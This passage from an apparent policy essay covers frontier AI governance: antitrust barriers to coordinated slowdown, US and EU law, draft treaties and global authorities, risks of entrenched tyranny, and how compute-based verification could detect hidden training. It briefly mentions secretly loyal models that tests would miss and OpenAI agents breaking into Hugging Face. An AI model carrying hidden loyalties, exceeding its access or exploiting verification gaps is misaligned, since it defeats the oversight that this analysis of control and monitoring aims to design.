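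METR's published record is evidence against the charge that it is simply a captive of Anthropic. Its reviewers wrote that the company's risk report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, an unwelcome finding for a company planning to sell shares to the public. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In the United States, national banks pay for their own federal supervision through compulsory fees, so industry funding does not by itself compromise an inspector. The supervisors are protected because a bank can neither withhold the fee nor dismiss them. Anthropic, by contrast, can end its arrangement with METR, and METR cannot delay a model.

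Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree on little else. But if companies compete on safety partly through reputation, as Amodei believes, statements like this one are part of how that competition is supposed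 to work, since recruits and investors have to decide whether to believe them.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Two teams in the race model could escape their dilemma by promising each other to be careful, but real companies face a legal obstacle as well as the temptation to cheat. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers could argue that they had agreed to limit output. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination the plan needs is "legally challenging".

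Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust law. A professional society of engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was unsafe in its own trade.

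Competition authorities have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, because companies can also collude in ways that make the public less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. All three could have cleaned it better than the law required, but they had agreed not to compete on doing so. If AI companies made a private agreement about safety, outsiders could not easily tell whether it set a minimum standard or a maximum.

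Companies can still generally develop common test methods and report incidents to one another, provided that they do not use the meetings to fix prices or release dates. They can also lobby jointly for a law that would slow all of them. The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although this would not stop customers from suing for three times their losses. Congress could pass an exemption from competition law. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can already sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and shield the companies from competition suits.

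The companies therefore have no reliable way to slow down together without the government's involvement. The accord brought officials and companies together to set standards, but it does not limit the pace of development or permit the companies to limit it themselves.

### What law would add

A law can bind companies that would not volunteer, and it can hold companies to their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. California took a modest step in this direction in January 2026, when it began requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and explain the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic's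 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator to what California and New York already require.

Neither California's law nor the current federal arrangements give anyone the power to stop a release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a 30-day window in which companies can show their most capable hacking models to national security agencies before launch. The scheme is voluntary and the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Amodei wants the government to have that power, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

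*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Proposal | Could block a dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
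| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposal | Would require approval before the release of any advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Could block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| EU AI Act | In force | Requires no approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring control before deployment, because a developer would need a decision in its favour before it could release anything. Under a power to block, by contrast, a model can be released unless officials find a reason to stop it in time. The SAFE AI Act overlaps most with Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, which could not dismiss them, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.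 At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in that time as it previously made in about three years.

The European Union already has binding rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that could pose systemic risks must also notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose such risks, and the largest known training run used about fifty times that amount. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall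 a model.

A voluntary code of practice shows providers how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, whereas a company that declines to sign the White House accord has no obligations under it.

Most of the European duties begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market, so they may not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Most of them probably would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model in July. American law could cover that model because the company and its computers are in the United States, but it would not have the same jurisdiction over a laboratory in China.

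## What a strong global authority would look like and who would control it

A rule can bind a company in California and a laboratory in China equally only if an authority above both governments imposes it or the two governments agree to it. No UN body today has the power to inspect data centres or stop a training run, so governments would have to create it. Proposals for doing so take four main forms.

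| Form | Power it needs | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Command over every state, with its own taxes, police and armed forces | Any great power until the government exists; afterwards, only rebels and people who work in secret |
| Treaty coalition led by the strongest states | Control over AI chips and training in member states, and enough pressure to bring outsiders into line | The leading states, which can veto decisions or withdraw |
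| International agency that licenses and inspects | Access to laboratories and data centres, and a penalty that member states will actually impose | A state that makes its own advanced chips, or can buy them from one that ignores the agency |
| Single joint project | A monopoly on training the most capable models | A rival power outside the project, and any company that nobody has forced to join |

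These forms can be combined. A coalition could set up an agency to carry out its inspections, and could later replace a ban with a joint project.

### World government and the vulnerable world

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government is one example. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code might also qualify if everyone adopted it and enforced it on everyone else. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every participant would prefer to avoid.

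The best-known argument for giving someone that ability dates from 2019, when Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without seeing their colour. Most have been white or grey, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Technological development will continue. People cannot undo an invention, and stopping all invention would be unrealistic and ruinous.
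2. At some point, development may produce a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.
3. Under present conditions, states cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every dangerous act, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
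4. Steering research away from dangerous inventions, or changing people's motives, would help only in some cases.
5. General protection therefore requires far more effective policing within states and far stronger governance between them.
6. Both take a long time to build, so it may be too late to start once the danger is obvious.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, deterrence would fail, and governments would have to intercept every attempt. They might make everyone wear a necklace of cameras and microphones, and use software to detect suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. In another example, the state that strikes first wins a nuclear war. Watching citizens would not help there, because the states themselves are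 the danger. Bostrom mentions that AI might put states in a similar position.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on the urn containing a black ball, and he argues only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it does not. He presents the argument as one reason for stronger governance, which people must weigh against other considerations.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, since one can equally imagine extreme disasters caused by too much government. The objection about small groups weakens the case for a strong global authority more when the threat is a homemade bomb than when it is advanced AI, which for now only a few very large organisations can build.

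*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. To stay in power, a world state would have to crush dissent, and it would want nuclear weapons and AI surveillance for itself. It might also use its power badly, just as many governments subsidise fossil fuels when they could discourage them. If it suppressed the wrong line of research, no other country could develop the remedy.

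Heavy policing could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for how large the effect would be. Ćirković recommends mapping future technologies and identifying the dangerous ones in advance, so that governments could watch a few kinds of work rather than everybody. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving abroad.

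These are strong objections to world government, but Bostrom's argument does not require one. It supports only the ability to resolve disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved, and *Enlightenment values* accepts that modest international policing of particular technologies might reduce risk. For AI, a treaty on chips and training might be enough.

### A treaty to keep superintelligence from existing

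The most detailed draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI expects that building a superintelligence with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and, at first, be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would set policy and the budget, and both countries would have to consent to every new decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, inspect facilities and update the technical rules. The council would appoint the body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss them. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change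 would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The rules on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and plans, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, although the technical body can exempt safe uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
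| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Scher and colleagues set the compute threshold for the ban low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep increasing what developers can do with the same amount of compute.

To stop developers from training in secret, the draft also regulates hardware. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

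The number 16 follows from the limits on training. In the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed can perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴.

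These limits would not work for long if research continued freely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After ten years at that rate, training a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at half speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in a little under five hours. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so a home computer would need about 14 to 47 hours. To prevent this, an authority would have to monitor people's homes, which is uncomfortably close to surveillance by Bostrom's necklaces.

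The draft therefore restricts research as well. States would prohibit or closely supervise research into more capable general-purpose AI, training methods that need less compute, ways to spread training across scattered machines, and better AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. One precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so the rules would mostly burden a small profession.

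The treaty would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues warned that controls on training would no longer be enough once someone had built a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, or that could do much of the work of AI research. A year later, METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what companies do with the models they already have, which would require more intrusive inspection than the draft describes.

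The draft bans advanced systems while researchers look for a way to control them, perhaps for decades, but it does not itself provide a way to make such systems obey anyone. Before lifting the ban, governments might require a research field that has solved alignment problems successfully for years, wide agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Someone would still have to judge whether these conditions had been met, and the Executive Council, which must approve any fundamental change, would have the final say.

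Either leading state could refuse to join, or could leave with 12 months' notice. During those 12 months, it would have to help the coalition make sure that it could not build superintelligence after leaving. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, might not sign as a state, but it could declare itself bound, as it has with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries would have little choice but to join, because the coalition would deny chips to those that refused and could impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, members could attack a facility developing superintelligence, provided that they limited the damage and publicly explained their reasons.

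### A licence or a monopoly

A licensing agency would let frontier development continue under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that national regulators first require developers to notify them of large training runs, then gradually move to approving the runs in advance. A developer would submit a safety case before training, protect the weights from theft, accept audits of its data centres, and pass another review before release. An International AI Agency would align these national rules and check that states enforced them. It would also help poorer countries share the benefits of AI, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear power.

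The agency's main sanction would be to stop states that did not take part from accumulating large numbers of the most advanced chips. This might work better than the equivalent sanction for nuclear materials, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the sanction would have little effect on a country that can make enough good chips itself, and the countries that control the supply could exempt themselves.

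When Belfield wrote, regulators had mostly settled on extra scrutiny for models above about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training altogether. The difference reflects a disagreement about whether regulators can tell which systems are acceptable. Today's safety cases rest largely on the models being weak, an argument that will not apply to advanced AI. The agency could refuse every application it could not assess, which would in effect be a ban, or approve them with licences that would not guarantee control.

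Belfield also describes a joint project, in which the United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies would pool their money and train frontier models together. Belfield prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and its allies helped to pay for, rather than to CERN, the usual comparison, because advanced AI has obvious military uses. The F-35 programme is also known for delays and overspending. The project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and eventually absorb the remaining private projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

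Belfield ranks the allied project above a purely private project and a national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. It ranks second to a national project for security, since more people would have access, and last for feasibility. The ranking for peacefulness seems too generous. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so China would see its main rivals combine to build a technology that might give them a decisive military advantage. It could respond by building its own, and the race would then continue between China and the allies.

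A project with a monopoly would need to include every capable state or have some means of stopping those outside. It would resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have owned the most dangerous nuclear facilities. The project would still have to solve the technical problem of controlling its AI, but no competitor would force it to hurry, and it could spend a year on testing if it needed to. However, one organisation would then have far more powerful AI than anyone else.

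### How the power to stop rivals could become permanent

An authority strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI could also stop anyone from challenging the people who run it. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2008), estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Caplan admits that this involves guesswork, and the figure is little help in judging any particular treaty. But he also argues that people who turn to world government to prevent a global catastrophe could help bring about a worse one, and that argument applies to a global AI authority.

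The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. As Caplan noted on Econlib (2005), the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its citizens resume fairly normal lives after Mao. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that to become permanent, a regime would first need to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

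Advanced AI would make it easier for a global authority to stay in power. If the authority covered the whole world, no outside competitor could overtake it or show its subjects a better way to live. It could use AI to read everyone's messages and find opponents before they organised. A dictator's death often brings change because the successors want something different, but an AI system could keep pursuing the dictator's goals indefinitely.

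A small group would also need fewer accomplices. In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders of elite units refused to storm the parliament. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did that work and obeyed perfectly, whoever commanded them would not need anyone else's consent.

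Progress on the technical problem therefore makes this political danger worse. A system that accepts every correction and instruction from its operators is what a would-be dictator wants. A system that refuses some orders is a safeguard against a coup, but it is not under full human control. Engineers might also secretly train a model to serve one person. If the model showed that loyalty only in rare circumstances, current tests would probably miss it.

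Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could assist authoritarian rule, because it centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is much more dangerous. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it, with very little public oversight. This is a good reply if the realistic alternative to the treaty is a race with one winner, but it is weaker if several developers stay close in capability, since each could then limit how the others used their power.

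The four forms also differ in how much power a tyrant would gain by taking control of them. Under a ban, inspectors have extensive powers over chips and researchers, but nobody, including the authority, has superintelligence. The ban's weak point is the technical body's power to grant exemptions above the threshold, because a state that obtained one for a supposedly safe project could use it to get ahead. A licensing agency leaves the systems with several companies, although it learns a great deal about all of them. A joint project has both the best AI and the power to exclude competitors, and a world government would also have an army. The ban therefore looks safest for preventing tyranny, for as long as it lasts.

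Even without tyranny, the authority might serve only its most powerful members. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) warns that measures to protect "humanity" can end up serving a global elite, because somebody has to decide what humanity needs. This might happen under MIRI's draft. The Executive Council could invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote unless the United States and China admitted them as members. Those two governments could change the limits on more than 180 other countries without those countries' agreement.

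### Safeguards and their cost

The obvious protection is to divide the authority's powers, so that whoever writes the rules does not also inspect, judge and punish. MIRI's draft partly does this. The technical body proposes changes and the council can reject them, while the United States and China each run their own checks, so they do not have to trust the technical body's. The dispute procedure is less well protected, because the council judges alleged violations and needs both members' consent, so either could block a finding against itself.

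Belfield discusses using hardware to divide control over large training runs. With multiparty control, the chips would start a run only after every party had approved it with its own cryptographic key. No government or company could then begin a run alone, even if it owned the building and the chips. Existing chips lack this feature, so engineers would have to develop it and make it resistant to tampering.

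The number of keys an action requires determines which mistakes are likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five key-holders, and that each has a 10% chance of approving something they should refuse and a 10% chance of refusing something they should approve. If their mistakes are independent, the chances of a wrong decision are:

| Keys needed to act | Acting wrongly | Failing to act when necessary |
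|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

An authority could require every key-holder to approve the training of a dangerous model, so that a deadlock means nobody trains it. But if stopping a run also required unanimity, a deadlock would let someone who is already breaking the rules continue. The authority could therefore allow any one key-holder to pause a run. A government might abuse this power by repeatedly pausing its rival's legitimate work. Pauses could expire after a few weeks unless a majority renewed them, which would limit the harassment but still leave time to investigate.

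MIRI's draft handles permission well, since inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any monitored run. It is less cautious in an emergency. If the director-general lowers a threshold because of a new danger, either country can restore the old one after 30 days by withholding approval. The draft partly makes up for this by letting states act on their own against anyone trying to build superintelligence, with the council reviewing any use of force. This avoids paralysis but may leave the final decision to the strongest state.

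A narrow mandate protects people whose work has nothing to do with superintelligence. The limit of 16 H100s would not affect home computers, and Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only what a very large majority strongly opposes. But a narrow rule is easier to evade. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on today's methods alone would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by other methods. Whoever interpreted the definition would have a lot of power over computing in general.

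Expiry clauses force an authority to justify itself repeatedly. They work well for emergency powers and for surveillance of researchers, where the danger is that temporary measures become permanent. They are riskier for the ban itself, because any state whose consent was needed for renewal could end the ban by refusing, perhaps just when it thought it could win the race. MIRI's draft instead keeps the ban in force and has a conference review the treaty every three years. However, a mistaken ban could then last a long time, since both leading states would have to agree to end it.

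Openness would help outsiders notice abuses, but some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. MIRI says the technical body could test new models to adjust the thresholds, and the detailed results would stay secret unless the director-general thought releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. The public would then have to accept severe restrictions without seeing why they were necessary. Judges or legislators with security clearance could examine the evidence, as they do for some national intelligence work, but their review would slow decisions that might be urgent.

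The main drawback of most of these protections is delay. The draft gives a state five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and lost their access within about two days, so a similar incident could be over before the accused government had to reply. A few weeks of argument between key-holders would do little harm in less urgent decisions, such as whether to permit a new training run. An authority could therefore pause systems quickly and approve them slowly, provided that somebody reviewed each pause soon afterwards.

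All these safeguards depend on the key-holders remaining independent of one another. The rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty hard to negotiate, but it also gives each a strong reason to watch for abuses by the other. If they agreed to divide the benefits between themselves, other countries could do little about it. A veto would also offer little protection if the other side had secretly gained a decisive lead in AI.

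## Whether forbidden AI development could be detected

An authority can stop only the training runs it knows about. Most proposals for verification, which means checking that the parties to an AI agreement are keeping it, start with chips. Building a frontier model takes compute, data and good methods. Chips are easier to track than data or methods, which people can copy in seconds, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and that companies must manufacture, ship, power and cool. A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

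### Choke points in the supply chain

A leading AI chip passes through very few factories on its way to a data centre. TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate, and depends on ASML's machines. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data quickly. TSMC also dominates the packaging of processor and memory together, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative with comparable scale or yield.

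Chips are fabricated about 16 weeks before they ship and packaged about 8 weeks before, so inspectors at a handful of sites could register every new chip well before anyone could use it. Production should also stay concentrated at these sites for a while, because new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

China is the main exception, because its manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without ASML's best machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, a very aggressive assumption, they would provide only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. But that is probably still a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents, far more than a secret project would need. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well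 as TSMC's.

### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide policing hardware into three tasks. An authority has to prevent forbidden uses of the chips it monitors, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing undeclared chips. For each task, they look for the facility size below which the measures stop working. They also compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find that the proposals focus most on chips already under monitoring.

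The simplest measure is for inspectors to visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that governments could start doing this immediately, since it requires access rather than new technology. However, counting chips does not reveal what they are being used for. This matters because most proposals would let data centres keep running existing models but forbid them to train more powerful ones.

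Inspectors can partly tell from outside whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange large updates to the model. To answer a user's question, a small group of chips can work alone and send out a few lines of text. Instruments on the power supply and network cables can detect some of this difference without exposing the company's code or its customers' data.

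Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be reliable against a government determined to cheat. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry text easily but not the updates that large-scale training needs. This limit will become less effective as researchers find ways to train models across scattered machines, and Barnett reports that frontier companies are still publishing such research.

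Another method is to re-run declared work. The operator records which programs and data the chips used and when. An inspector picks some of the records, repeats that work on other chips and checks that the results match. AI chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers twice, so the inspector has to allow for small differences. Both sides also need to trust the facility that repeats the work, because it handles the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" for rival governments.

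Re-running can establish that the records are true, but inspectors must also check that they are complete. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or just under 1% of the month's total. To rule out even one such run a month, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the centre's work.

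Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would make the records harder to falsify. It would sit on every cable into or out of a data centre and compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, but they could later choose some at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The device should make it very hard to get the results of undeclared work out through those cables, but it would not stop the chips from doing that work.

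If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. But across 100,000 chips, false records at that rate could hide as much work as 100 chips can do, and the authority might eventually have to worry about operations that small.

Engineers can also build controls into chips. A chip could confirm its location by answering signals from servers at known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was less than 150 kilometres from the server. The method depends on protecting the secret key that identifies the chip. Other designs add a secure processor that checks the chip's work or refuses to run anything without a valid licence.

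Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that in less than two years, engineers could probably design and test one such processor that could be added to existing chips. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that monitoring mechanisms still had to get beyond prototypes and become strong enough to withstand attacks by governments.

A few teams are testing these methods on real hardware. Amodo describes its own pilot of re-running in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the idea. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. Both projects are tiny compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips.

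| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which declared chips are present, and whether they are on | Usable now, wherever a government grants access |
| Power and network measurement | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | Instruments exist, but nobody has shown that they reliably identify forbidden work |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | Pilot on one rack |
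| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether the operator has changed its records of what went in and out | Published design |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the chips cannot easily join a large training run | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Controls built into chips | Where a chip is and what it may run | Prototypes |

If these methods leave too much doubt, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect controlling monitored chips to remain feasible however small the forbidden projects become, although the cost will rise. This is technically plausible, but switching off a data centre also stops the lawful services that pay for it, so governments would be under pressure to accept weaker checks instead.

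### Following new chips

To track new chips, an authority would register each one at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. It would refuse transfers to anywhere else and halt production at any factory it could not track. In the worst case it could halt all production, since so few factories are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten find no point at which this tracking would stop working either, although a few missing chips matter more when a forbidden project needs fewer chips. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be so large and complex.

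No authority yet tracks chips this way, and many have reached China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Public trade statistics contain traces of this smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. That analysis appeared in September 2026, long after many of the chips would have arrived.

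Smuggling under today's rules does not prove that tracking chips under a treaty would fail. The United States is now trying to keep chips out of China, which wants them, without China's help and without a register of where every chip is. Under a treaty between the two countries, both would have promised to report their chips. Barnett judges that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

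### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, apparently measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The estimate of smuggling into China is similar, which makes the figure more believable.

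A million H100s working together could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes and match the largest training run known in mid-2026 in about two weeks. The chips are unlikely to be in one place, so a million is best read as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But one percent of them would make a cluster of 10,000. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, so both the total and the untraced part have probably grown since.

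Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15% of the 20.2 million, using permits, company documents and satellite images. But it looked only for very large sites, and a government with legal powers could find many more by asking the owners.

Satellites are the best way to look for data centres in a country that does not cooperate. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so large data centres need conspicuous cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of many hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 can fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

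The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to set the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody can completely rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

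Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need, but so do millions of ordinary businesses. As forbidden projects get smaller, finding hidden chips therefore becomes infeasible before the other two tasks do.

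### What a hidden site could do

How much this matters depends on how long a small site would take to break the rules. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3 days. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, would need about 5 years. The draft's figure is about two years because it assumes faster, less precise calculations.

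| H100s at the site | Detection by satellite if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reliable | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 16 | Very poor | 5 years | 5,000 years |

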